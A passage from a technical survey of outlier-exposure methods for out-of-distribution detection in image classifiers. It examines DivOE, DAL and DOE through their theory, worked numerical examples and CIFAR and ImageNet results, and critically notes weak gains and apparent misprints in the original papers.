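Any further steps also end at 0.40. The point moves away from $x = 0$, where the two classes are equally likely, because the relevant decision boundary separates accepted inputs from flagged ones. If the detector accepts inputs with a top probability of at least 0.75, that boundary is at about $x = 0.55$, so the outlier starts 0.25 away from it and ends 0.15 away.

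The slope of the loss is 0.29 at $x = 0.3$ but only 0.01 at $x = 0.01$. Ordinary gradient steps would hardly move the second point, which the network already rejects easily. With the sign function, both points move by 0.05, so DivOE can use very easy outliers.

Gradient steps have a larger effect on real images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and thousands of tiny changes add up when each is in the direction that raises the loss. Zhu and colleagues found that the steps raised the outlier loss by an average of 10.84 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 18.81 at $\epsilon = 0.05$. An even prediction over 100 classes has a loss of only 4.61, so after such a rise the network must give most classes almost no probability. Many changed outliers therefore move far beyond the decision boundary, into regions where the network is confident. In one of the paper's examples, the network confidently predicted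 one known class and then, as $\epsilon$ increased, others.

### The contrast with adversarial training

The update rule is projected gradient descent (PGD) with ascent steps instead of descent steps, a standard tool of adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to attackers by altering images too slightly for a person to notice and teaching the network to give the same answer as before. In that setting, the radius $\epsilon$ represents the largest change an attacker could make without being noticed.

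DivOE assumes no attacker. Its changes to the outliers may be visible, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the new outliers can be from the originals. It leaves half of the outliers unchanged so that training still covers the original pool. Changing all of them made detection worse than with OE.

DivOE's method is close to that of ATOM, the adversarial version of greedy sampling, which already perturbed half of its outliers in the direction that most misled the model. DivOE mainly adds the claim that such perturbations help with ordinary, unattacked OOD data.

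### What Theorem 3.1 shows

The theory behind DivOE assumes a mixture of two Gaussian clouds. ID data are centred at $\mu$, outliers at $-\mu$, and both have spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier accepts $x$ when $\theta^Tx$ is positive, with $\theta$ computed by averaging the training points. The share of outliers it accepts falls as $\mu^T\theta/(\sigma\|\theta\|)$ rises, and Theorem 3.1 gives a lower limit for that quantity, which holds with high probability:

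$$\frac{\mu^T\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|} \ge \frac{\|\mu\|^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\|\mu\|^{3/2} - \frac{1}{2}\sigma^2(a-\tau(\epsilon))}{2\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)+\|\mu\|^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of training points. The constant $a$ limits how far the outliers lie from the boundary on average, and $\tau(\epsilon)$ is how much the gradient steps tighten that limit. A larger $\tau(\epsilon)$ raises the right-hand side, which lowers the upper bound on the error.

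With $\|\mu\| = 4$, $\sigma = 1$, $a = 0.9$ and very many training points, the right-hand side is 0.944 without gradient steps. If the steps contribute $\tau = 0.5$, it rises to 0.975, and the bound on the share of accepted outliers falls from 17.3% to 16.5%. The bound is very loose, since the best linear classifier for these two clouds would accept about 0.003% of the outliers.

Zhu and colleagues also assume the theorem's most important premise, that gradient steps bring outliers closer to the boundary and that $\tau$ generally grows with $\epsilon$, based on plots from their experiments. If so, a larger radius should keep helping, but the experiments contradict this. A more serious problem is that the OOD data in this setting come from the same distribution as the original outliers. The theorem therefore does not cover kinds of novelty that the pool lacks, which is the problem DivOE was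 meant to solve.

### Results against outlier exposure

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet for ten epochs with outliers from Tiny-ImageNet. In the code that Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) released, the ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50. The outliers for it come from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, and the test sets contain images of plants and animals, scenes, places and textures.

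| ID data | FPR95, OE | FPR95, DivOE | AUROC, OE | AUROC, DivOE | ID accuracy, OE | ID accuracy, DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.76% | 11.66% | 97.53% | 97.82% | 94.51% | 94.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.67% | 24.80% | 91.89% | 92.91% | 75.41% | 75.24% |
| ImageNet | 61.94% | 60.12% | 81.58% | 81.96% | 75.90% | 75.73% |

The standard deviation of FPR95 over repeated runs was at most 0.51 points, so each of the three gains is unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. On ImageNet, DivOE would wrongly accept 6,012 of 10,000 OOD images, compared with 6,194 for OE. With house-number digits as ID data, FPR95 fell from 3.99% with OE to 2.24% with DivOE.

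The results are less even across the separate CIFAR test sets. The FPR95 figures below are for the default settings, and their averages differ slightly from those above.

| Test set | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, DivOE | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 21.88% | 11.85% | 54.31% | 33.56% |
| Places365 | 45.22% | 43.34% | 77.18% | 75.14% |
| LSUN, cropped | 1.02% | 3.21% | 4.84% | 12.50% |
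| iSUN | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.20% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The entire average gain comes from Textures. On the other four sets, average FPR95 rose from 11.56% to 11.65% for CIFAR-10 and from 20.54% to 21.97% for CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues take the large gain on Textures as evidence that changed outliers resemble OOD inputs close to the ID data. Another possible explanation is that sign steps cover a picture with a fine pattern of noise, and a network that learns to reject such patterns might get better at rejecting close-ups of cloth or bark without improving much elsewhere.

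DivOE's lead may also depend on the set-up, since in the comparison by Yao and colleagues it beat OE on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

### Pools that contain only easy outliers

DivOE helped much more when Zhu and colleagues removed the hard outliers from the pool. They ranked the Tiny-ImageNet pictures by hardness, using POEM's boundary score, and kept only the easiest. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-10.

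| Easiest outliers kept | OE | NTOM | POEM | DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 19.87% | 19.90% | 20.30% | 15.95% |
| 30,000 | 21.90% | 24.12% | 21.77% | 16.82% |
| 10,000 | 26.19% | 25.89% | 28.10% | 17.52% |
| 5,000 | 31.28% | 29.03% | 27.42% | 20.96% |

NTOM and POEM had few hard outliers left to choose from, but DivOE makes its own. The best evidence for DivOE is that it did nearly as well with 5,000 easy outliers as OE did with 50,000.

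The size of the benefit also depends on the pool. In a separate test of smaller pools without this deliberate selection, 5,000 outliers gave an FPR95 of 15.16% for OE and 14.41% for DivOE, an improvement of less than one point, compared with more than ten here. A team that can collect a fair number of moderately hard pictures needs gradient steps less.

These experiments don't show whether DivOE would help the bird classifier whose pool contains no birds, because they test on textures and scenes, which are coarse-grained novelty. DivOE might help, since all the outliers in that pool are easy, but a traffic cone altered with noise until the network mistakes it for a song sparrow may have little in common with a real bird of an unknown species.

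### Combinations with other methods

Because DivOE only edits images, it can be combined with other training losses and selection rules. Zhu and colleagues added it to five methods. In these experiments, NTOM and POEM use the energy loss. OECC is a variant of OE that adds control over confidence, and DOE perturbs the network's weights instead of the images. The figures are FPR95 values.

| Method | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DivOE | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DivOE |
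|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy loss | 18.15% | 16.03% | 27.86% | 24.71% |
| NTOM | 17.76% | 15.30% | 27.58% | 25.97% |
| POEM | 17.81% | 15.22% | 26.50% | 25.05% |
| OECC | 17.65% | 14.18% | 28.51% | 26.13% |
| DOE | 7.39% | 6.51% | 30.69% | 20.26% |

Nine of the ten gains are between 0.9 and 3.5 points. The exception is DOE on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell by more than ten points. DOE alone wrongly accepted 26.37% of iSUN pictures and 18.35% of resized LSUN pictures, where plain OE makes almost no mistakes. Adding DivOE cut these figures to 0.75% and 0.17%, which accounts for nearly four fifths of the improvement. On Places365, the one set where DOE is far better than OE, DivOE made almost no difference (40.50% and 40.48%). The large gain therefore comes mostly from fixing a weakness specific to DOE. The combined method also kept DOE's lower ID accuracy, at 71.43% compared with 75.41% for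 OE.

Adding DivOE to MixOE made it worse, raising FPR95 from 13.32% to 14.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.46% to 36.72% on CIFAR-100. Most of the increase came from the cropped LSUN scenes. MixOE already trains on few whole outliers, and altering some of its training pictures again probably makes its training data even less like ordinary photographs.

### The radius, the target score and ordinary augmentations

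The radius $\epsilon$ must be neither too small nor too large, but its effect is not smooth. The table gives FPR95 with half of the outliers changed.

| $\epsilon$ | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, Textures | CIFAR-100, LSUN cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OE) | 13.62% | 27.29% | 54.31% | 4.84% |
| 0.005 | 12.90% | 25.59% | 40.33% | 9.38% |
| 0.01 | 12.26% | 29.06% | 36.30% | 30.08% |
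| 0.05 | 11.69% | 24.29% | 33.56% | 12.50% |
| 0.125 | 12.05% | 24.94% | 41.54% | 9.31% |

Zhu and colleagues recommend $\epsilon$ values from 0.05 to 0.1. They suggest that very large changes destroy a picture's content, so the result is no longer more informative than the original. That could explain the last row, but not the jump at 0.01 on CIFAR-100, where DivOE did worse than OE because errors on the cropped LSUN scenes rose sixfold. Anyone who tunes $\epsilon$ on a single kind of validation data could easily choose such a value.

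The number of steps matters less. On CIFAR-100, one step gave an FPR95 of 25.58%, two gave 24.94% and five gave 24.80%. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so an iteration took 0.41 seconds with one step, 0.47 with two and 0.57 with five, compared with 0.22 for OE. Two steps are probably enough for most purposes. The steps can also target a detection score instead of the OE loss. Targeting either MSP or energy improved on OE, and Zhu and colleagues recommend MSP.

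To test whether DivOE needs the gradient at all or whether any alteration would do, the researchers replaced the gradient steps with other changes and kept the rest of the method fixed. One of these changes was AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of the same picture. The table again gives FPR95.

| Change to the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (OE) | 13.76% | 27.67% |
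| Gradient steps that make outliers easier | 13.20% | 27.36% |
| Random noise | 13.19% | 26.16% |
| CutMix | 13.95% | 28.46% |
| Mixup | 12.87% | 25.70% |
| AugMix | 12.41% | 25.40% |
| Gradient steps that make outliers harder | 11.66% | 24.80% |

The direction of the steps matters, since reversing it removes most of the benefit. But random noise alone gives about a quarter of the gain on CIFAR-10 and half of it on CIFAR-100, and AugMix gives 64% and 79%. Much of the gain comes from altering some of the outliers in almost any reasonable way. (Yao and colleagues found that noise made detection worse, but they used a different loss and a different pool.)

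The case for gradient steps is even weaker with the energy loss. On CIFAR-10, plain mixup lowered FPR95 from 18.69% to 14.82%, while gradient steps lowered it from 18.15% to 16.03%. On CIFAR-100, gradient steps lowered it more, by 3.15 points compared with 2.22 for mixup. Mixup's improvements are consistent with the good results of diverseMix with the same loss.

Zhu and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to generate outliers from scratch. With these outliers, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 87.09% and ID accuracy fell to 31.73%. They say the method was hard to train in their setting. Gradient steps on the generated images lowered FPR95 to 69.69%, which was still far worse than with real outliers.

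### Whether a changed outlier can become a known class

DivOE pushes outliers towards what the network classifies as ID data. If a changed picture showed a known class, training on it as an outlier would teach the network to reject valid inputs. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the process starts from an outlier and small pixel changes rarely alter what a picture shows. Their example pictures still show their original content at $\epsilon = 0.15$, three times the default, although the noise is visible.

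This reply is convincing for photographs. Changing each pixel by 13 brightness levels will not turn a traffic cone into a sparrow, even if the network then classifies it as one. The nearly unchanged ID accuracy also supports the reply. It is weaker for ID images that were in the pool from the start, because DivOE raises the network's certainty about them before penalizing it, and for inputs with few dimensions. In the one-dimensional example, a radius of 0.3 would move the outlier to $x = 0.6$, where it cannot be distinguished from a real ID input with the same value.

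The reply also weakens the claim that DivOE increases diversity. If a changed cone is still a cone, then by the class-based definition of Yao and colleagues the outliers are no more diverse than before. Zhu and colleagues measure diversity by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points, which they compute between two halves of the outliers. It rose from 0.059 with OE to 0.113 with DivOE on CIFAR-100, and from 0.052 to 0.304 on CIFAR-10. But this distance is small between two random halves of any large set, however varied the set is. A high value mainly reflects a difference between the halves, which one would expect when DivOE changes half of the pictures.

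Training with outliers may also do harm that accuracy on the usual test images doesn't measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with OE and one without. OE lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes whose style or quality had shifted. DivOE trains the network to give low confidence on distorted pictures, so it could plausibly lower accuracy further on pictures such as a blurred photograph of a song sparrow. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy only on the usual test images.

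*phepy* (2025), a study of detectors on toy problems, creates outliers by taking a gradient-sign step from ID inputs. As a safeguard, it adjusts the step length during training so that the boundary tightens without lowering confidence on ID data. One possible check is that the average ID confidence stays above 0.95. DivOE keeps $\epsilon$ fixed, but a similar check on held-out ID images would be easy to add.

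Like OE, DivOE trains the network to spread its prediction evenly over all classes, including for changed outliers. *AOE* argues that this erases useful relations, such as the likeness between a school bus and the known class "truck". Its target is instead a softened copy of the network's own prediction, obtained by dividing the logits by a learned temperature. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and a temperature of 4, a prediction of 87%, 12% and 2% becomes a target of 51%, 31% and 19%. Compared with OE, this lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 9.11 points for far-OOD data but only 0.64 for near-OOD data. This target may suit DivOE's unchanged outliers better than its changed ones, which often resemble a known class only because of the gradient steps.

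### Later methods that edit images

The 2025 and 2026 methods closest to DivOE start from ID data or generate new pictures rather than editing real outliers. *BOOD* (2025) uses almost the same update rule, but applies it to the features of ID images near a class boundary. It takes gradient-sign steps until the classifier's prediction changes, takes a fixed number of further steps, and decodes the result into a picture. Its stopping rule adapts to each image, whereas DivOE uses a fixed radius. However, features that leave one known class may enter another. If a song sparrow's features change until the classifier predicts "green jay", the decoded picture could be an acceptable green jay, and therefore not an outlier.

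Other methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *GOOD* (2025) uses gradients to steer this process towards OOD regions at the pixel level. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), the earlier Dream-OOD perturbs the text embeddings that guide the model, and NCIS replaces that simple perturbation with one that follows the shape of the ID data. *RODEO* starts from an ID image and guides the denoising with CLIP, so that the result is no longer ID but stays close to the ID data.

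Editing an image with a diffusion model can change what it shows, which DivOE's small pixel changes cannot do. In *Diffusion-Based Semantic-Discrepant Outlier Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yoon (2023) used a diffusion model to corrupt the main object in CIFAR-10 images while keeping the background. Yoon (2024) published examples that include a car without wheels, a bird with four legs and a dog with a beak. The detector's AUROC was 98% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

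Keeping the background also makes it harder for a network to tell outliers from ID images by the style of their dataset, the shortcut described in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A network can still use this shortcut with DivOE's changed outliers because they look like Tiny-ImageNet pictures. The shortcut is much less useful when the outlier is an ID image of a bird edited to have four legs, still on its original branch. Such edits carry a greater risk of mislabelling, since an edit that leaves the bird looking normal puts a valid ID image among the outliers.

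## Training on the worst distribution near the outliers

DivOE moves each outlier within a fixed pixel radius, and its theory covers only OOD data from the outliers' own distribution. Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL; Wang et al., NeurIPS 2023) assumes that real OOD data come from a different distribution, a certain distance away. It trains the classifier on the worst distribution within a chosen radius of the outliers. If the loss is low there, it is at least as low on every other distribution within the radius.

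### Measuring distance by the cost of moving mass

DAL measures the distance between two distributions by the work needed to turn one into the other. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand with a total mass of one. A transport plan $\pi$ states how much sand goes from each place to each other place, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

$$W(D,D') = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(D,D')}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\left[c(x,x')\right]$$

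Here $\Pi(D,D')$ is the set of all plans that turn $D$ into $D'$, and $c(x,x')$ is the distance between two points.

Suppose the auxiliary outliers lie on a line, half at 0 and half at 4, and the real OOD data lie half at 3 and half at 9. Moving the outliers from 0 to 3 and from 4 to 9 shifts them by an average of 4. Moving them from 0 to 9 and from 4 to 3 shifts them by an average of 5. The distance $W$ is the smaller average, so $W = 4$.

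This distance, $W$, limits how much worse a classifier can do on real OOD data than on its training outliers. If moving an input by one unit changes the outlier loss by at most $L$, then the average loss on real OOD data is at most $L\cdot W$ higher than on the training outliers. For example, if $L = 0.5$ and $W = 4$, it is at most 2 higher. The distance term in the bound for ordinary OE comes from this limit.

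### The worst distribution within a radius

DAL considers every distribution within distance $\rho$ of the outliers, a set called a Wasserstein ball, and minimises

$$\hat R_I(w)+\alpha\sup_{W(D',\hat D_A)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\left[\ell_{\text{OE}}(x)\right]$$

where $\hat R_I$ is the average cross-entropy on the ID training images, $\hat D_A$ is the sample of auxiliary outliers, $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ is the loss from OE and $\alpha$ is the weight on outliers. At $\rho = 0$ the ball contains only the original outliers, and the objective is the same as in OE.

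Wang and colleagues chose a Wasserstein ball because it includes distributions in which the inputs themselves have changed. Several other kinds of ball can't contain new inputs. A ball based on the χ² divergence, for example, only allows the existing outliers to become more or less frequent, so if the pool contains only cones and armchairs, every distribution in the ball does too.

The radius limits the average distance the outliers move, so some can move far if others stay where they are. In the example with $W = 4$, we can move a quarter of the outliers all the way to the real OOD data and leave the rest in place. The average distance moved is then 1, so a ball of radius 1 contains a distribution in which one example in four is real OOD data. The distance from this distribution to the real OOD data is 3, down from 4 for the original outliers.

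### From an infinite search to one search per outlier

Nobody can search through every distribution in the ball directly, because there are infinitely many of them and no finite list of numbers describes them all. A duality theorem turns the problem into a separate search for each outlier. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Each of the $m$ outliers has a mass of $1/m$. Choosing a distribution in the ball means choosing where to send this mass, with an average distance of at most $\rho$.
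2. Replace the limit with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance. The new total is $\gamma\rho$ plus the average loss after the move, minus $\gamma$ times the average distance. For any plan within the limit, this is at least as high as the loss itself, since $\gamma\rho$ covers the whole cost of the distance.
3. Without a shared limit, the outliers no longer affect each other. For each outlier $x$, we can look for the destination with the highest loss after paying for the distance, $\phi_\gamma(x)=\sup_{x'}\{\ell_{\text{OE}}(x')-\gamma c(x',x)\}$.
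4. Every price gives an upper limit on the worst loss in the ball, so take the price that gives the lowest one.

By the theorem, this lowest limit is exact:

$$\sup_{W(D',\hat D_A)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\left[\ell_{\text{OE}}(x)\right]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\left(\bar\phi_\gamma+\rho\gamma\right)$$

where $\bar\phi_\gamma$ is the average of $\phi_\gamma(x)$ over the $m$ outliers.

For example, suppose a single outlier's loss starts at 0, rises by 2 over the first unit of distance and by 0.5 over each of the next four, then stays flat. With $\rho = 3$, the worst loss is $2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3$. With a penalty of 1 per unit of distance, the penalized loss is highest after one unit, and the total is $3 + (2-1) = 4$. With a penalty of 0, the outlier moves five units and the total is again 4. With a penalty of 0.5, the total is $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$, which equals the worst loss.

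### One training step

DAL searches in the network's feature space. Wang and colleagues say that a search over pixels is slow and easily gets stuck at poor solutions. They split the network into a feature extractor $e$ and a last layer $h$, and look for a change $p$ to each outlier's features:

$$\phi_\gamma(e(x))=\sup_p\left\{\ell_{\text{OE}}\big(h(e(x)+p)\big)-\gamma\|p\|_1\right\}$$

where $\|p\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes. With the CIFAR settings, one step goes like this:

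1. Draw 128 ID images and 256 outliers, and compute the outliers' features.
2. Start each $p$ as tiny random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Take ten gradient steps that raise the outlier loss minus the penalty $\gamma\|p\|_1$.
4. Replace $\gamma$ with $\gamma-\beta(\rho-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of $\|p\|_1$ over the batch and $\beta$ is a step size. Keep the result between 0 and a maximum, $\gamma_{\max}$.
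5. Update the whole network to classify the ID images correctly and to give even predictions on the changed features.

Step 4 adjusts $\gamma$ to keep the average change near $\rho$. Suppose $\rho = 10$ and $\beta = 0.01$. If the average change is 14, $\gamma$ rises by 0.04, which increases the penalty on distance in the next batch. If the average is 4, $\gamma$ falls by 0.06. The search in step 3 needs only the last layer, so it takes little compute, and an epoch of DAL takes half as long as an epoch of DOE.

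The printed algorithm conflicts with the rest of the paper in two places. The objective puts $\alpha$ on the outlier loss, but the algorithm puts it on the ID loss. This makes no difference in the CIFAR experiments, which use $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the outliers would have half the weight of the ID images under the objective but twice their weight under the algorithm. The objective is safer to implement because the theory depends on it. The algorithm's rule for limiting $\gamma$, $\min(\max(\gamma,\gamma_{\max}),0)$, is also wrong, since it always gives zero and would remove the penalty. The text says $\gamma$ should stay between 0 and $\gamma_{\max}$, which requires $\min(\max(\gamma,0),\gamma_{\max})$.

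### Where the algorithm departs from the theory

The exact worst distribution can look very different from what ten gradient steps produce. In the one-dimensional example used for DivOE, an outlier at 0.3 had a loss of 0.737, and moving it by 0.1 raised the loss to 0.771. With 100 outliers at 0.3 and $\rho = 0.1$, moving all of them by 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.771. Moving only one by 10 uses the same budget but raises the average to 0.833. Moving a smaller share further brings the average closer to 0.837, which is the original loss plus $\rho$ times the steepest slope of the loss.

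The same thing happens with any linear last layer if neither the features nor the loss has an upper limit. The worst loss in the ball is then the ordinary outlier loss plus $L\rho$, where $L$ depends only on the last layer's weights. Solving DAL's feature-space problem exactly would therefore amount to OE plus a penalty on a steep last layer, much like the gradient penalty in GReg+. DAL's actual algorithm starts with almost no change to each outlier and takes ten steps, so it mostly changes many outliers moderately. These moderate changes may well be more useful for training than a few extreme ones, but the theorem would not explain why.

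The features also change as the network trains, so the distance between the outliers and the real OOD data differs in each epoch, and a radius of 10 has no fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies only in feature space. The changed features may not correspond to any image.

### Why a larger radius is not always better

For the network $\hat w$ that DAL trains, the bound on the detection risk (the expected ID loss plus $\alpha$ times the expected loss on real OOD data) is

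$$R_D(\hat w)\le\min_w R_D(w;\rho)+\alpha L\max(W-\rho,0)+\epsilon$$

$R_D(w;\rho)$ is the same risk with the worst distribution in the ball replacing the real OOD data, and $\epsilon$ is the error from limited training data. The middle term, the bias, comes from the part of the distance that the ball does not cover. With $\alpha = 1$, $L = 0.5$ and $W = 4$, the bias is 2 at $\rho = 0$, 1.5 at $\rho = 1$ and 0 at $\rho = 4$.

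The first term rises in the meantime. A larger ball contains everything in the smaller one and more, so its worst distribution can only be worse. At $\rho = 1$, the bias has fallen by 0.5, but the worst loss may have risen by up to $L\rho = 0.5$, which would cancel the benefit. The bound improves only if the network can keep its loss rising more slowly than that around the outliers. Beyond $\rho = 4$ there is no bias left to remove, while the first term can keep rising. Nobody can simply set $\rho$ to 4 either, because $W$ depends on OOD data that nobody has seen. (The error $\epsilon$ contains a term divided by $\rho$, so the bound is also useless for a radius close to zero.)

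A large ball is harmful mainly because it can include the known classes. If the ID data are at distance 8 from the outliers, a ball of radius 1 contains a distribution in which one example in eight is an ID image, by the same argument as before. A ball of radius 8 contains the ID data themselves, so the classifier has to be both confident and unconfident on the same photographs of song sparrows.

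No network can do both, and with 200 bird species and $\alpha = 1$, the best compromise on such a photograph is to give 50.25% to the correct species and 0.25% to each of the others. The classifier could still identify the species, but it would lose about half of the confidence that separates known birds from new ones. DivOE avoids most of this risk by making only small pixel changes. Changes in feature space lack this protection, since a large enough one can move a cone's features to any point, including the middle of the sparrow cluster.

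### The radius in experiments

Wang and colleagues varied $\rho$ together with $\beta$ and $\gamma_{\max}$. The table gives FPR95 at $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma_{\max} = 10$ on CIFAR-10, and at $\beta = 0.001$ and $\gamma_{\max} = 0.5$ on CIFAR-100.

| Radius $\rho$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.91% | 33.10% |
| 0.1 | 2.98% | 32.25% |
| 1 | 2.56% | 30.40% |
| 10 | 2.58% | 31.70% |
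| 100 | 95.48% | 87.47% |

Detection changes little up to $\rho = 10$ and collapses at 100. There, the FPR95 of 95% and the CIFAR-10 AUROC of 50.70% are about what a detector would get if it could not tell ID from OOD data. The collapse fits the theory, but the small differences among the other radii give the theory little support. Increasing the radius a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10, improved FPR95 by 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100.

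The safe range of $\rho$ depends on the other settings. On CIFAR-10 with $\gamma_{\max} = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, detection had already collapsed at $\rho = 10$, with an FPR95 of 90.97%, probably because $\gamma$ changes too abruptly. If the outliers in one batch barely move, $\gamma$ falls by $\beta\rho = 10$, from its maximum to zero, and the next batch has no penalty on distance. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute such failures to features moving so far that they occupy regions belonging to ID data.

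The DAL experiments also varied the search. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 36.47% with no search steps, 34.12% with one, 30.38% with ten and 31.73% with 200, so the search helps and ten steps are enough. The paper says that DAL still beats OE when each step is 100 times the default size, but its results list an FPR95 of 95.07% for CIFAR-100 at that size. The AUROC in the same column is 91.17%, which is so much better than that FPR95 would suggest that one of the two figures may be a misprint.

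### Results with 80 Million Tiny Images

The main experiments use a Wide ResNet and outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images whose labels match the known classes. The table reports FPR95, averaged over five coarse-grained test sets in the first two columns. In the third column, the known classes are from CIFAR-10 and the OOD data are CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the known classes than the coarse-grained test images do.

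| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 4.67% | 43.14% | 29.40% |
| DOE | 3.97% | 40.95% | 29.75% |
| POEM | 2.81% | 34.77% | 35.11% |
| DAL | 2.68% | 29.68% | 25.45% |

On CIFAR-10, DAL would wrongly accept 13 fewer of 10,000 OOD images than POEM, a difference too small to rank them. On CIFAR-100, DAL leads POEM by 5 points and OE by 13.5. Nearly three quarters of the improvement over OE comes from two test sets. The share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 46.73% to 19.35% on house numbers and from 47.97% to 26.05% on the iSUN scenes. DAL and OE were almost equal on the LSUN scenes. DAL also kept its accuracy on the known classes, at 95.01% for CIFAR-10 and 76.13% for CIFAR-100.

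Much of DAL's lead over OE comes from longer training. Wang and colleagues trained DAL for 50 epochs and OE for ten. When they also trained OE for 50 epochs, its FPR95 fell to 3.07% on CIFAR-10 and 37.35% on CIFAR-100. The extra epochs account for about 80% of DAL's lead on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100. The remaining leads are 0.4 and 7.7 points.

DAL's lead over OE also depends on the score. The table uses MSP for both. With ASH, a score that first removes many of the weaker features, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 33.82% for OE and 29.73% for DAL, a gap of 4.1 points, even though OE had only ten epochs. Switching from MSP to ASH lowered OE's FPR95 by more than nine points but barely lowered DAL's.

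DAL still outperforms OE in repeated runs, but by less than the main table shows. Over five runs on CIFAR-100, DAL averaged 30.17% with a standard deviation of 0.29 points, and OE averaged 41.47%. The main table reports DAL's best run and an OE figure worse than any of the five OE runs. On CIFAR-10, the printed OE average of 3.40% includes a run listed as 1.08%, but that run's results on the separate test sets average 4.08%. With this corrected, OE averages 4.00% and DAL 2.61%.

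Another experiment kept the feature extractor fixed and trained only the last layer. This set-up is the closest to the theory because the distances between features don't change during training. On CIFAR-100, DAL had an FPR95 of 43.37%, compared with 50.09% for OE. This lead of 6.7 points is half the lead with full training, so part of DAL's benefit seems to come from features that adapt to the changed outliers.

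On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DAL made 395 fewer mistakes per 10,000 OOD images than OE, although AUROC was nearly the same (94.34% and 94.20%). Wang and colleagues argue that the changed outliers cover hard novelty because they lie close to the ID data. The equal-length comparison doesn't include this test, so training time may explain some of the gain. The outlier pool, 80 Million Tiny Images, was also unusually suitable because CIFAR-100 was drawn from it, an advantage that a bird classifier would not have if its pool contained no birds.

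### ImageNet

An appendix repeats the comparison on ImageNet, with outliers from a cleaned part of ImageNet-21K and a much smaller radius of 0.1. According to the text, DAL detects outliers best, but with the usual MSP score its average FPR95 was 46.57%, worse than DOE (41.86%) and POEM (44.93%) and about the same as the energy loss (46.90%).

DAL's lead over OE is uncertain because the table contains a misprint. It gives OE an average of 52.60%, the same number as OE's result on SUN, a set of scenes, but OE's four separate results average 47.93%. DAL leads by 1.4 points if the average is the misprint and by 6 points if the SUN result is.

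DAL reached an average FPR95 of 31.71% when Wang and colleagues combined it with ASH. Much of this result is due to ASH, which had an FPR95 of 50.68% on a network trained without outliers, compared with 73.04% for MSP. The ImageNet table has no results for OE, POEM or DOE with ASH, so it doesn't show how much DAL adds over them. The average also hides large differences between datasets. No outlier method helped with the plants and animals in iNaturalist. DAL with MSP accepted 74.23% of them, slightly more than the 72.72% for a network trained without outliers. But on the Places365 scenes, DAL lowered FPR95 from 74.15% to 5.83%.

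### Changing the weights instead of the data

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, proposed an earlier worst-case method, Distributional-agnostic Outlier Exposure (DOE). It leaves the outliers alone and changes the network's weights while processing them. If a weight of 2 multiplies a feature of 3, the result is 6. Raising the weight by 10% gives 6.6, exactly as if the feature had been 3.3. More generally, if $V$ is the weight matrix of a layer, $z$ is its input, $A$ is any matrix of the right size and $\eta$ is the size of the change, then

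$$V(I+\eta A)z = V\big((I+\eta A)z\big)$$

Applying a changed layer to the original input (left side) gives the same result as applying the original layer to a changed input (right side). Changing the weights therefore has the same effect as transforming the data, without anyone having to design the transformation. When many layers change at once, the equivalent transformation can be complicated.

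After a warm-up with ordinary OE, which takes the first five of ten epochs on CIFAR, each step goes like this:

1. Draw ID images and outliers.
2. Find a small change to the weights that makes the network do worse on the outliers, using one gradient step.
3. Average this change with those from earlier steps, because a single batch gives an unreliable estimate.
4. Compute the outlier loss with the changed weights and the ID loss with the original ones, then use both to update the original weights.

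In the second step, DOE tries to raise the network's regret, which is its loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss any network could have there. Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that regret is a better target than loss alone because some distributions may be hard for every network. For the OE loss, though, the two differ only by a constant, because the lowest possible loss is the same for every distribution. A network reaches it by always giving every class equal probability.

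Any advantage must therefore come from how DOE estimates regret. DOE multiplies all the logits by a common factor and squares the slope of the outlier loss with respect to that factor. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the slope is 0.76 and the estimate is 0.58. Both are zero when the logits are equal, so the estimate is mostly another measure of overconfidence.

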